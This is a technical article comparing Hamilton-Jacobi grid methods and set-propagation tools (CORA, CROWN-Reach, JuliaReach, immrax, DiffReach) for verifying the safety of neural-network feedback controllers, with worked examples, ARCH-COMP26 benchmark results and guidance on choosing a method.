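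The policy value function V_π for an unlimited horizon satisfies this definition when there is no disturbance and V_π has a gradient. It never exceeds l, so it is positive only at safe states. As the policy moves the state forward, past moments drop out of the minimum over the future and no new ones enter, so V_π cannot fall. The control u = π(x) therefore gives ∇V_π · f(x, u) ≥ 0, which is more than the definition requires. So and colleagues use this result to train barrier functions for systems with limited actuators. A filter can choose the permitted control closest to the main controller's output. At least one permitted control always exists, because π(x) satisfies both the inequality and the actuator limits. Even a poor policy gives a valid barrier function, but V_π may then be positive only on a small region.

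Relying on the gradient can cause problems in practice. In the one-state example with an unlimited horizon, V_π is 1.2 at the tipping point of 0.8 and at most 0 just beyond it. The gradient at x = 0.79 does not reflect this drop. With a = 1, the inequality still allows the state to move outward at 1.21 units per second, which carries it past the tipping point. Checking V_π at the predicted next state avoids this problem because it does not use the gradient.

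A computer can also estimate V_π without a value network, while the system is running. At each control update, it simulates the main controller's proposed action for one step and the frozen policy from then on. If the lowest margin in the simulation is positive, the action goes ahead; otherwise the policy takes over. The computation grows only modestly with the number of state variables, and there is no value-network error to bound. But for TaxiNet, a ten-second prediction with ten updates per second needs 100 rendered images. At the controller's normal rate of 33 images per second, this takes about three seconds, and each decision is due in a tenth of a second.

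The prediction also covers only a finite horizon, so new moments enter the minimum as the window moves forward, and the estimate can fall even under the policy itself. Requiring each simulated run to end inside a certified set such as C removes this weakness if the simulation and the certificate both match the real system. When there is a disturbance, simulating only a few possible disturbance signals can miss the worst one, and the filter may then approve an unsafe action.

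## How set-propagation verifiers treat the same loop

A set-propagation verifier follows all the trajectories from a set of initial states at once. It encloses the initial states in a simple shape and moves the enclosure forward in time, keeping every reachable state inside. If the enclosure never touches the failure set, every initial state is safe. If they touch, the analysis is inconclusive, because the enclosure also contains states the system can't reach.

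Most of these tools assume sample-and-hold control, in which the network reads the state at fixed times and the actuator holds each output until the next. The computation therefore proceeds one control period at a time.

### One control period

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes the cycle for its tool, DiffReach, and other forward verifiers work similarly. In the one-state example ẋ = x + π(x), without the bump or a disturbance, suppose the state lies between −0.1 and 0.1 when the network reads it, and the actuator holds the control for 0.1 seconds.

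The tool first computes output bounds for the network over the enclosure. On this range the network is exactly −1.6x, so the control u lies between −0.16 and 0.16. The tool then adds u to the state as an extra variable with u̇ = 0 and propagates the enlarged set through the equations of motion. Dropping u from the resulting set gives the starting enclosure for the next period. The tool also checks whether the enclosure intersects the failure set at any time during the period.

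In this example the state after h seconds is eʰx₀ + (eʰ − 1)u. Most nonlinear systems have no such formula, so many tools use a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in the initial state and time plus an interval that bounds its error. DiffReach finds the polynomial by inserting a guess for the trajectory into

x(τ) = x₀ + ∫ (x(s) + u) ds, with s running from 0 to τ,

and using the result as the next guess. Starting from the constant x₀, two rounds give x₀ + (x₀ + u)(τ + τ²/2).

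To bound the error, the tool picks a trial interval, say ±0.00002, adds it to the polynomial and repeats the integration. Since u = −1.6x₀, the size of x₀ + u is at most 0.06. The new error is at most 0.06·τ³/6 + 0.00002·τ, or 0.000012 after 0.1 seconds. This is smaller than 0.00002, which proves that the true trajectory stays within 0.00002 of the polynomial. If the new error were larger, the tool would widen the interval and try again.

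### Why enclosures grow

The calculation above used the relation u = −1.6x₀. A tool that keeps only the two intervals loses this relation, so it has to combine the state 0.1 with the control +0.16, which the network never produces there. The upper end of the enclosure then moves to 1.105 × 0.1 + 0.105 × 0.16 = 0.127, while the true states shrink to within ±0.094 because the control pushes them inward. The excess compounds each period. After 15 periods (1.5 seconds), the enclosure reaches the failure set at |x| = 2, while the true states are all within 0.04 of the origin.

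With several state variables, enclosures also grow because their shape doesn't fit the set, which is called the wrapping effect. It appears clearly in TORA, a standard test system in which a spring ties a cart to a wall and the controller turns a weighted arm inside the cart. Apart from a small push from the arm, the cart's position and speed move around a circle at one radian per second. The initial states form a square 0.1 wide, which turns but hardly changes size. After one second it has turned by one radian, and an upright box around it must be 1.38 times as wide. If a verifier draws a new upright box around the turned previous one every second, the width grows about 640 times in 20 seconds, to 64, while the permitted region is 4 wide.

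### How four tools limit the growth

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the four tools in this year's friendly competition for verifying loops with neural network controllers.

CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. Rotating a zonotope rotates each vector exactly, so rotation causes no wrapping. The state and control can also share factors, which preserves the relation between them. In the one-state example, if x₀ = 0.1a and u = −0.16a, the next state is 0.1105a − 0.0168a = 0.0937a, which is the true result. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the factors, so it can represent a set that nonlinear dynamics have bent. CORA passes the set through the network layer by layer and can automatically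 refine its approximation of individual neurons.

CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, uses methods from the α,β-CROWN family to bound the network's output between two linear functions of the state. It inserts these functions into the Taylor model of the plant, so u remains a function of x apart from the gap between the two bounds. It also divides the initial set into many parts and processes them in parallel.

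Shen and Chou write that earlier tools of this type, including CROWN-Reach, typically pass only intervals between the two stages, but CROWN-Reach's developers describe it as combining the linear bounds with the Taylor models symbolically. Both accounts could be right if the tool draws a box around the state set to compute the linear bounds and then applies those bounds to the full Taylor model. This would preserve the relation between state and control, but the bounds would be looser than necessary whenever the box fits the state set badly. DiffReach avoids the box by computing the bounds directly in the variables of the Taylor model.

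JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. When the combined error is too large, it relies heavily on splitting. For TORA with a ReLU network, it divides the initial states into 240 boxes and analyses each separately.

immrax, from Georgia Tech, turns the propagation of a box into a single simulation. The simulated variables are the lower and upper limits of each state variable, and their equations make each limit move fast enough that no trajectory can cross it. A trajectory can leave the box only through a face, so each limit has to keep up only with the states on its own face. In the one-state example with continuous feedback, the upper face is the single state 0.1, where the velocity is −0.06, and the interval shrinks at the correct rate. For most of its competition results, immrax used a newer algorithm that replaces the box with a polytope and updates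 it using the linearized motion around a central trajectory. This should reduce wrapping.

Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with immrax on a quadrotor. immrax was slightly faster, but its enclosures were much larger, and in up to 95 percent of cases they grew until the numbers overflowed. Shen and Chou developed one of the two tools. They attribute immrax's speed to lightweight interval propagation, so the result may not apply to the polytope algorithm. DiffReach also has trouble with long horizons. When Shen and Chou extended a quadrotor analysis to five times its original length, 42 percent of the enclosures became infinite, and splitting the initial set reduced this to 24 percent.

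### Holding the control between samples

The fixed-policy equation uses F(x) = f(x, π(x)), which updates the control at every instant, so it does not model sample-and-hold. The difference is small when the hold is short. Near zero in the one-state example, a hold of h seconds multiplies the state by 1.6 − 0.6eʰ in each period. For h = 0.1 this factor is 0.937, compared with 0.942 under continuous feedback. The factor reaches −1 at a hold of about 1.47 seconds. With any longer hold, the state overshoots the origin by more each period, so the sampled loop is unstable near zero even though the loop is stable under continuous feedback.

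The overshoot is harmless for shorter holds because the network's output levels off beyond 0.5, but it can cause a failure if the hold exceeds about 1.67 seconds. With a hold of 1.8 seconds, a start at 0.5 overshoots to −1.01, past the tipping point at −0.8, and enters the failure set after 3.5 seconds. The continuous analysis had certified every start within 0.8 of the origin as safe for all time.

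A continuous model can also violate a specification that the sampled loop satisfies. In the competition's single-pendulum benchmark, the angle must enter a permitted range within half a second and stay there until one second has passed. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for a control period of 0.05 seconds. immrax, which supports only continuous feedback, found an initial state from which the pendulum enters the range too late. Replacing sampled control with continuous control can therefore make the loop look either safer or less safe than it is.

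A Hamilton-Jacobi solver can model the hold exactly by adding u to the state. Between samples, it solves the equation over (x, u) with u̇ = 0. At each sample, it replaces V(x, u) with V(x, π(x)), because the new output overwrites the held one. For the taxiing aircraft, adding u increases the grid from about one million nodes to 104 million.

Alternatively, the engineer can solve one period from each node by holding u at the controller's output at that node and following the dynamics to the next sample. The node's new value is the lower of the smallest margin along the way and the interpolated value at the end. Without a disturbance, this takes one short simulation per node, which can be reused for every period. With a disturbance, each node needs a small optimization over the disturbance signals possible within a period.

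The method of Lin and colleagues for perceptual errors can provide a bound with less computation. A held control is the policy's response to a state up to one period old, so the change in state since then acts as an error in the policy's input. At ten updates per second, the aircraft's offset changes by at most 0.24 m in a period and its heading by about 2 degrees. Adding these amounts to the error limits accounts for the hold but enlarges the tube.

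Set-propagation tools have difficulty with very fast controllers because each update requires another network analysis and adds more error. A tool that works period by period would need infinitely many updates to analyse continuous control. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak replace the network with a piecewise-linear function plus bounded noise. A network verifier checks that the network's output stays within the noise bound, and a reachability tool then analyses the simpler loop in continuous time. They applied this method to the taxiing aircraft, but found that some of the checks were difficult for existing network verifiers.

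### The 2026 competition

The competition, now in its eighth year, ran all four tools on the same server. Its organizers say they do not intend to rank the tools, and they chose the 12 benchmarks by compromise among the participants. In the table, which covers 11 of the benchmarks, a time means the tool proved the requirement, "violated" means it found a counterexample, and a dash means it reported no result.

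| Benchmark | State variables | Control period | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 0.1 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.12 s | 0.49 s |
| TORA, ReLU network | 4 | 1 s | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | – | 66 s |
| TORA, sigmoid network | 4 | 0.5 s | 4.7 s | 7.1 s | 0.04 s | 0.15 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 0.2 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | – | 7.1 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 0.05 s | 4.1 s | 0.65 s | violated | 4.1 s |
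| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | 0.05 s | undecided | 67 s | – | 825 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 4 | 0.02 s | violated | violated | – | violated |
| Airplane | 12 | 0.1 s | violated | violated | – | violated |
| Attitude control | 6 | 0.1 s | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | unclear | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 0.1 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 1 s | undecided | – | – | undecided |
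| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 0.2 s | 412 s | 135 s | – | undecided |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 0.2 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 0.02 s | 227 s, smaller set | undecided | – | – |

Some entries need qualification. immrax's result for attitude control is a violation in its results table but a proof in the accompanying text. CORA's proof for the cart and pole covers only an initial set with each side cut to 40 percent of its length, or 2.6 percent of the original volume. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor's requirement only for an initial set a hundred times narrower in each of six variables. CROWN-Reach's undecided entry for the cart and pole appears in its table as "Balancing", presumably the same benchmark.

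The remaining benchmark, VerticalCAS, is an aircraft collision-avoidance system with nine networks, one for each previous advisory. The requirement covers every acceleration that the pilot may choose after an advisory, but the tools considered only two rules, in which the pilot always chooses either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. For the mildest of four initial climb rates, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety under both rules. For the other three they found violations, which are valid counterexamples to the full requirement because the pilot may choose those accelerations. The proofs are weaker than the full requirement because a choice that is worst at one step may lead to a better advisory at the next, so the most dangerous sequence could follow neither rule.

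Both navigation controllers have two hidden layers of 64 units, but the robust one was trained on sets of uncertain states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 25 parts for the robust controller and 640 for the standard one. How a network responds to small changes in its input can thus affect the difficulty of verification more than its number of neurons does.

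The cart and pole is hard partly because its short control period requires 500 network analyses over ten seconds. Sasaki and colleagues say the docking benchmark is unsolved because of its nonlinear requirement, which limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. But according to CORA's entry, the enclosure itself explodes over time, so the requirement can't be the only obstacle.

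Each network has at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and none takes a camera image as input. The outcomes are nearly the same as in 2025. The main change is that JuliaReach's proof for the double pendulum took 14 minutes instead of 40.

### Working backward from the failure set

Forward enclosures work poorly when a controller can pass an obstacle on either side. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz et al., 2022) demonstrates this with a ground robot that starts about five units in front of a square obstacle. Its network imitates a velocity field that leads above the obstacle from some starts and below it from others. Midway between the two routes, the velocity falls to zero one unit in front of the obstacle. The reachable states therefore form a horseshoe around the obstacle, and any convex enclosure of them also covers the obstacle. Splitting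 the initial set would help only if the split followed the dividing line the network learned, which Rober and colleagues consider difficult in practice.

A backward analysis instead finds the states that lead into the obstacle. For a continuous loop, this can be done by reversing the velocity field, without inverting the network. A sampled loop can't be reversed this way, because the held control depends on the earlier state, which is the unknown. Inverting the network doesn't help much either. In the one-state example, the output −0.8 could have come from any state above 0.5. More generally, a ReLU maps every negative number to zero, and many weight matrices have no inverse.

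Rober and colleagues avoid the inversion by starting without the network. They first compute a box around the backreachable set, which contains every state from which some admissible control leads into the target in one step. They find the box by minimizing and maximizing each state variable, and for a linear plant each of these optimizations is a linear program. CROWN then bounds the network over this box between two linear functions. A second round of linear programs minimizes and maximizes each variable again, with the control restricted to lie between those functions. The resulting box contains the backprojection set, the states that the policy drives into the target.

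In the one-state example, suppose the actuator holds each control for 0.223 seconds, so the next state is 1.25x + 0.25u. Let the target be the part of the failure set from 2 to 2.5. The first step ignores the network and allows any control between −1 and 1. States between 1.4 and 2.2 can then reach the target in one step. This range is small enough for linear bounds on the network to be tight, and CROWN's bounds are exact here because the network is constant at −0.8 over the range. Solving 1.25x − 0.2 = 2 and 1.25x − 0.2 = 2.5 narrows the range to 1.76 to 2.16. Using that interval as the next target gives 1.57 to 1.89, and further repetitions approach the tipping point at 0.8.

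Boxes cause wrapping in backward analysis too. To limit it, Rober and colleagues keep the constraints from all later steps in each linear program, so a state counts only if it can pass through the whole sequence of boxes and reach the target. They also divide the backreachable set, concentrating on the parts farthest from states that reached the target in simulations. Even very fine divisions leave some excess, because a path can pass through every box without staying in the true backprojection sets. On a two-variable test system, the final box had nearly six times the area of the smallest box around the true set.

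For the ground robot, the backward sets stay close to the obstacle and never intersect the initial states. The proof took 2 seconds, whereas the inconclusive forward analysis took 0.5 seconds. Analyzing a six-variable linear model of a quadrotor took 28 seconds with the guided division, compared with 3,796 seconds for the earlier method with uniform division. The first backward box for the quadrotor lay inside the target, so no state outside the target can enter it in one step, and the proof therefore holds for any number of steps. However, the target includes only speeds up to 1 along each axis, so the proof doesn't rule out a faster pass through the obstacle.

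Rober and colleagues enclose nonlinear dynamics between piecewise-linear functions and use mixed-integer programs, which can represent a ReLU network exactly. Their analysis revealed a fault in a second robot, whose network outputs a heading between 0 and 2π. The correct heading jumps from near 0 just above one line to near 2π just below it. Because the network is continuous, it must output π somewhere in between, which steers the robot into the obstacle. The ACAS Xu counterexample of Bak and Tran also involved a wrapping angle, but as an input.

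### States that may fail and states that must succeed

When there is a disturbance, "the states that lead to the target" can have two meanings. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that may reach the target, under at least one allowed disturbance, from states that must reach it, under every allowed disturbance. Suppose a disturbance shifts the next state in the example above by up to 0.05 in either direction. The states that may enter the interval from 2 to 2.5 run from 1.72 to 2.20, and those that must enter it run from 1.80 to 2.12.

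To prove that the system avoids a failure set, an analyst needs all the states that might reach that set, so an approximation can include extra states but not omit any. A proof that the system reaches a goal needs states that are guaranteed to reach it, so the approximation can omit states but not add any. A forward analysis needs an over-approximation of the reachable states in both cases.

| Claim | Forward proof | Backward proof |
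|---|---|---|
| The system avoids the failure set | An over-approximation of the reachable states misses the failure set | An over-approximation of the states that may fail misses the initial states |
| The system reaches the goal | An over-approximation of the reachable states lies inside the goal | An under-approximation of the states that must succeed contains the initial states |

The backward reachable tube in Hamilton-Jacobi analysis contains the states that may fail, since the disturbance acts against the controller.

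Akinwande and colleagues compute the over-approximation without the limits on the control that Rober and colleagues require. They start with the whole operating region, find a box around the states that may reach the target, and repeat the calculation with that box as the region. Each round tightens the approximation of the dynamics. For the attitude-control system over five steps, this took less time than Rober and colleagues' method and gave a box with about 3,000 times less volume. Part of the difference arises because Rober and colleagues' method often reached its time limit.

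To compute an under-approximation, the program instead proposes a box of candidate states, often based on sampled states that reached the goal. It then runs a sound forward analysis and accepts the box only if every resulting state lies in the goal, so a poor choice of box wastes time but cannot make the result wrong.

FABRIC combines the two directions by running forward from the initial states for most of the horizon and backward from the target for the last few steps. Proving that the loop reaches a goal requires the forward enclosure to lie inside the backward set at the step where they meet. Proving that it avoids a failure set requires the forward enclosure not to intersect the backward sets at that step, or the failure set at any earlier step.

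Akinwande and colleagues tested this on three systems from the competition, with newly trained networks. On TORA, where forward analysis alone takes 2 to 3 seconds, the backward steps made verification three to five times slower. On the unicycle, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds for the largest network. Replacing the last three of its 50 steps with backward steps cut this to 385 seconds for proving that the system reaches the goal and 409 for proving avoidance. A single forward run can establish both claims, but proving them separately was still 3.7 times faster in total. For attitude control, proving avoidance became about 1.7 times faster, but proving that the system reaches the goal became slower, and proving both took up to twice as long as forward analysis alone.

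## The two approaches compared on tightness, cost and guarantee

Everett, Habibi and How wrote in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) that Hamilton-Jacobi methods "do not account for NN control policies". In 2025, Lin and colleagues applied a Hamilton-Jacobi solver to neural network policies and claimed "significantly tighter guarantees" than set-based tools provide.

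The first statement describes the software available at the time, and it also applies to Flow* and CORA, two set-propagation tools for systems without networks. CORA now competes in the neural network category, and CROWN-Reach uses Flow* to analyse the plant. Hamilton-Jacobi solvers needed a similar but fairly small addition, since they use only the network's output or output bounds at each grid node.

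Everett and colleagues also argue that it is excessively conservative to bound a network's output over a whole set of states and then apply both extremes from every state in the set. Each output box in Lin and colleagues' method covers only the perceptual errors at a single node, so the objection applies more strongly to a set-propagation tool that bounds the network over a large enclosure and keeps only the interval.

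### One rover, two tools

The claim of tighter results rests on one experiment, in which a rover drives at 1 m/s, turns at up to 1 radian per second and must avoid a round obstacle of radius 1 m on its way to a goal. Its policy is a small ReLU network with two layers of 128 units, trained to imitate a planner. The rover's position estimate can be off by up to 0.5 m in each coordinate, and its heading estimate by up to 0.1 radians. Lin and colleagues bounded the network's outputs with α,β-CROWN and solved the equation on a grid with 100 nodes per axis.

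The competing tool was NNV 2.0, a 2023 verification toolbox, which started from the obstacle and ran the loop in reverse. NNV bounds the network's outputs by passing star sets through the layers. Each point in a star set is a centre plus a combination of fixed vectors whose coefficients satisfy linear constraints. NNV then uses CORA's zonotopes to propagate the set through the equations of motion, and encloses the result in an axis-aligned box after every step. Lin and colleagues cut the obstacle into 100 slices by heading, so that the sine and cosine of the heading vary little within each slice.

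The table gives the volumes of the two tubes in m²·rad. The last two columns are limits that follow from the rover's speed and turn rate alone, not from the experiment, and they hold whatever the network does.

| Horizon | Hamilton-Jacobi | NNV | Ratio | Limit from speed | Limit from speed and turn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 | 44.4 | 27.9 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 | 79.0 | 40.7 |
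| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 | 123.4 | 59.8 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 | 177.7 | 86.8 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 | 241.8 | 123.1 |

The rover covers T metres in T seconds, so it can hit the obstacle only if it starts within 1 + T metres of the obstacle's centre. The first limit is therefore the volume of a disc of that radius over all headings, which is 2π²(1 + T)².

The second limit allows for the turn rate. From a given start and heading, the positions that the rover can reach within T seconds under any steering form a region of area T³/3 and perimeter 2T + T². (This holds for all the horizons in the table.) Widening the region by the obstacle's radius of 1 m adds the perimeter times 1 m, plus π. The resulting area is the same for every heading, so the volume is

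2π(π + 2T + T² + T³/3).

### What the volumes show

At every horizon, the volume of NNV's tube exceeds the limit set by the rover's speed. If the volumes count each state once, the tube must include states from which the rover could not reach the obstacle in time even by driving straight at it. This excess must come from the way NNV propagates and boxes the rover's motion rather than from loose bounds on the network, because the limit holds for any steering. An engineer could remove it by discarding every state more than 1 + T metres from the obstacle's centre, which would cut the volume at 2.5 seconds from 365 to at most 242.

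The Hamilton-Jacobi tube's weakness is that its volume is between 94 and 98 percent of the limit for arbitrary steering, so the solver would have found nearly the same tube with no information about the network. One possible reason is that errors of half a metre can make this network steer into the obstacle from almost every start where a collision is possible. But the policy was trained to avoid the obstacle, so it seems more likely that the output bounds spanned nearly the full range of turn rates, in which case the true tube could be much smaller than both computed ones. The ratio of 3.17 compares two over-approximations, and the experiment does not include a simulation-based estimate of the true tube, which would show how loose each one is.

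Grid error also matters for this comparison. Moving the tube's boundary outward by 0.1 m, half the grid spacing along the course, would add about 11 to the volume at 2.5 seconds, while the computed tube and the limit for arbitrary steering differ by only 8. The solver's actual error is probably smaller than half a cell, and it is easy to measure by solving the equation with the turn rate left free and comparing the volume with the formula. However, no plausible grid error would close the gap to NNV.

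#### Does the gap grow with time?

Lin and colleagues attribute the rising ratio to the wrapping effect. The ratio would rise anyway, because both volumes include the obstacle, whose volume is 2π², or about 19.7. With a short horizon, this shared part makes up most of both volumes, which keeps the ratio close to 1.

Subtracting the obstacle's own volume leaves the volume that each method adds around it. Lin and colleagues do not calculate this, but by their figures NNV adds 4.1, 3.7, 3.7, 3.8 and 3.6 times as much as the other method at the five horizons, with no upward trend. If NNV began by enclosing the round obstacle in a square, its starting volume was 25.1 instead of 19.7, and the ratios are 3.4, 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.6. Either way, most of the overestimate is proportional to the added volume and is present after half a second. NNV's tube has about the volume it would have if the rover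 could approach from every direction at 1.2 to 1.3 m/s.

Lin and colleagues got more direct evidence from a second run, in which NNV propagated each piece of the set separately instead of boxing the pieces together after every step. At one second, the ratio fell from 2.38 to 2.04, so the repeated boxing caused only about a quarter of the gap. They could not continue much beyond one second because the number of pieces grows exponentially in this mode.

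### How much the setup favoured the grid

A grid solver is well suited to finding every state that leads to an obstacle, but a set-propagation tool has to start from an unusually large set to do this. Each of the 100 slices covers the obstacle's full width of 2 m, and with the perceptual error NNV has to bound the network over inputs at least 3 m wide, compared with the 1 m boxes used in the Hamilton-Jacobi computation.

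*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* says that large initial sets make the approximations of a network loose, and recommends dividing the sets. Using linear programs and a divided input set, its method produced bounds five times less conservative than those of an earlier semidefinite-programming method, in 1/150 of the computing time. NNV might have done much better if the slices had also divided the obstacle by position.

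The experiment also compares only with NNV, which is not among the four tools in the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe. Two of those tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, preserve the relation between state and control, which the upright boxes in this test discard. The experiment supports the claim of tighter results than NNV in this configuration, but not a claim about "tools" in the plural.

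A fairer comparison would give both approaches the same network bounds, divide the obstacle by position as well as heading, and include one of the stronger tools. It would also need a longer horizon, because the rover covers only 2.5 m in 2.5 seconds, too little for the quality of the policy's decisions to noticeably affect the volume.

### What the answers cost

The Hamilton-Jacobi computation took about 27 seconds on one graphics card, 17 to compute the network bounds and 10 to solve the equation. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores for all five horizons. That is about 33 times as long, but the hardware was so different that the ratio is weak evidence about the algorithms' relative speed.

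Reported run times can be misleading. Tabbara and colleagues found that an established Hamilton-Jacobi toolbox needed 8,046 seconds to cover a 25-second horizon for a car-like vehicle with three state variables, while their own cell-by-cell method took under 3 seconds on an equally fine grid. Lin and colleagues solved the taxiing aircraft's equation, also with three state variables, over a 20-second horizon in at most 2 seconds. Their grid had a little over half as many nodes, so most of the difference between their time and the toolbox's 8,046 seconds must come from the software, the hardware and the settings.

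How the computation grows is a better basis for comparing the two approaches. The computation for a grid depends on the number of state variables and hardly at all on how many starting states are of interest. For set propagation, it depends mainly on the size of the initial set, the number of control periods and how often the tool has to split. It grows much more slowly with the number of state variables than it does for a grid. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, for example, includes a system with 270 state variables.

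Using either method to produce the other's kind of answer can take a great deal of computation. In the competition's unicycle benchmark, JuliaReach took 7 seconds to verify an initial set 0.05 m wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 radians wide in heading. Covering the rover's whole state space with boxes of that size would take 50 million boxes and, at the same rate, about 11 years of computation. Larger boxes would be enough in open ground, but the total would still be far above 27 seconds. Conversely, a grid for the competition's 12-variable quadrotor would have 10¹² nodes with only ten per axis.

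### What a verdict of "safe" is worth

When a set-propagation tool reports that an initial set is safe, its enclosure already includes the error from every approximation it made. If a coarse setting makes the enclosure too large, the tool fails to reach a verdict rather than reaching a wrong one, provided that the model is right and the software has no bugs. Rounding errors must also be accounted for, and JuliaReach does this for the plant with interval arithmetic.

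Tabbara and colleagues point out that standard grid solvers do not account for discretization error, so the computed tube is guaranteed neither to contain the true one nor to lie inside it. Lin and colleagues write that the grid method "avoids this compounding error entirely", which is correct for the error caused by wrapping. However, the grid method has other errors that also build up over the time steps, and nobody has bounded them for the rover.

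NNV's tube is much too large, but every state outside it is safe in the model. The Hamilton-Jacobi tube is smaller and probably closer to the true tube, but a state just outside it might be unsafe. That risk hardly matters for a rover that will keep a metre clear of the boundary, but it does matter to a certifier who has to sign a statement about every state outside the tube.

The cell-by-cell method gives a guarantee on a grid but can leave some cells undecided. For the car-like vehicle, Tabbara and colleagues classified 83 percent of the cells before any refinement and left 17 percent undecided. An ordinary solver would have labelled all the undecided cells, probably most of them correctly. The control was free in this example, so the undecided share could be larger or smaller for a fixed policy.

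Verdicts of "unsafe" need a different kind of proof, because an enclosure that touches the failure set proves neither safety nor failure. CORA first simulates random runs, and if one violates the requirement, it encloses that run with reachability analysis to rule out a simulation artefact. An engineer can do the same with a run that follows the worst disturbance, read from the gradient of V. The grid solution, though itself unproven, then supplies a candidate violation for the set-propagation tool to prove.

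### Choosing a method

For a given system and policy, an engineer can work through the following steps. The early ones rule out the most options.

1. *Map or verdict.* To learn where in the state space the policy fails, use a grid if the dimension allows it. To check one specified set of starting states, begin with a set-propagation tool.

2. *Number of state variables.* Up to four variables, a grid of 100 nodes per axis is practical: the values take 0.4 gigabytes for four variables. For five variables the same spacing takes 40 gigabytes, so the grid has to be coarser, as it was for the office robot. With six or more, the choice is between set propagation for a verdict and a learned value function for a map.

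3. *Size of the initial set and its margin.* The harder a tool has to work, the larger the set is compared with its distance from failure. If the enclosure grows out of control, split the set, starting with the variables in which it is widest relative to that distance. If thousands of pieces are not enough and the system has four variables or fewer, go back to a grid.

4. *Disturbance.* Without a disturbance, simulate from stored network outputs instead of solving the equation. If a disturbance can change at every moment, solve the equation where the dimension allows it. Set-propagation tools also cover such disturbances, but each one widens the enclosure in every period.

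5. *Hold period.* Work out how far the state can move during one hold. If the distance is small compared with the safety margin, the continuous equation is adequate, with the movement added to the perceptual error. Otherwise the grid computation has to model the hold explicitly, or a set-propagation tool can do so. Very short holds over a long horizon favour the continuous equation.

6. *Shape of the failure set.* A limit on one variable suits either approach. Curved limits, or limits that link several variables, are easy to express as a failure function but harder to compare with an enclosure. If the policy can pass an obstacle on either side, use a grid or work backward from the obstacle.

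7. *Certificate.* If someone has to rely on a proof, an ordinary grid solution isn't enough. Use it to find the region that appears safe, then prove that region safe with a set-propagation tool or the cell-by-cell method.

#### The taxiing aircraft

The aircraft has three state variables, its operator would want to know about every position and heading on the runway, and the errors in the state estimate change from moment to moment. These conditions favour solving the equation on a grid. During one hold of a tenth of a second, the aircraft moves sideways by at most 0.24 m, which is small on a runway 20 m wide. The failure set is a simple limit on the offset.

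The camera is another reason, because a set-propagation tool needs a formula for everything between the state and the control, and the rendered image has none.

To get a certificate, the engineer could give a set-propagation tool the steering formula, limits on the estimation error, and a small set of starts around the centreline. With three variables and no network left in the loop, the problem should be manageable. The engineer can use the grid solution to choose which coverage to try. The start on the centreline becomes unsafe at a coverage of about 0.9968, so a proof at 0.99 has some room for a loose enclosure, while one at 0.996 has almost none. Neither method can prove the error limits, which come from test images.

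#### The quadrotor

The competition's quadrotor has 12 state variables, which is too many for a grid. Other features of the task also suit set propagation. The initial set is specified, with positions and velocities within 0.4 of zero and all other states exactly zero. There is no disturbance, the controller holds each output for 0.1 seconds, and the requirement is a band for the altitude.

The choice of tool still makes a large difference. Sasaki and colleagues report that CROWN-Reach had to divide the initial set into 1,024 parts and took about a hundred times as long as CORA, and that JuliaReach failed on the full set. An engineer whose first tool fails should therefore try another before blaming the controller.

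If the operator also wanted a map of all the starting states from which the quadrotor recovers, the practical choice would be to learn a value function and check it with simulations, but there would be no formal guarantee that the map is correct.

#### The docking spacecraft

The docking benchmark has only four state variables and no disturbance, but none of the tools has proved the full requirement. The spacecraft may start between 70 and 106 m from its target along each axis, with a velocity of up to 0.28 m/s in each direction. For 40 seconds, its speed must stay below

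0.2 + 0.002054 × distance,

in metres and seconds. Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear requirement. The initial set suggests a further reason. At its nearest corner, the spacecraft is 99 m away and the speed limit is 0.403 m/s, while the fastest permitted start has a speed of 0.396 m/s. The margin there is 0.007 m/s before the spacecraft has even moved, so an enclosure that overestimates the speed by 2 percent already touches the failure set. When JuliaReach used half the range of velocities, the smallest initial margin rose to about 0.2 m/s, and the proof took 7 seconds.

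A grid can handle four variables. With 100 nodes per axis covering the positions and speeds that the spacecraft can pass through, the spacing is about 0.8 m and 0.012 m/s. Since there is no disturbance, the engineer only has to simulate the one-second hold once per node and can reuse the result for all 40 periods. The speed limit goes into the failure function unchanged.

This grid is too coarse to show whether the nearest corner is safe, because the margin there is smaller than the grid spacing. It would show how the margin varies over the rest of the initial set. The engineer could then divide the set into boxes for a set-propagation tool, with large boxes where the spacecraft starts slowly or far away and very small ones near the corner. If the proof still fails in the smallest boxes, the obvious next step is to simulate from the corner itself, at full speed, to look for a real violation.
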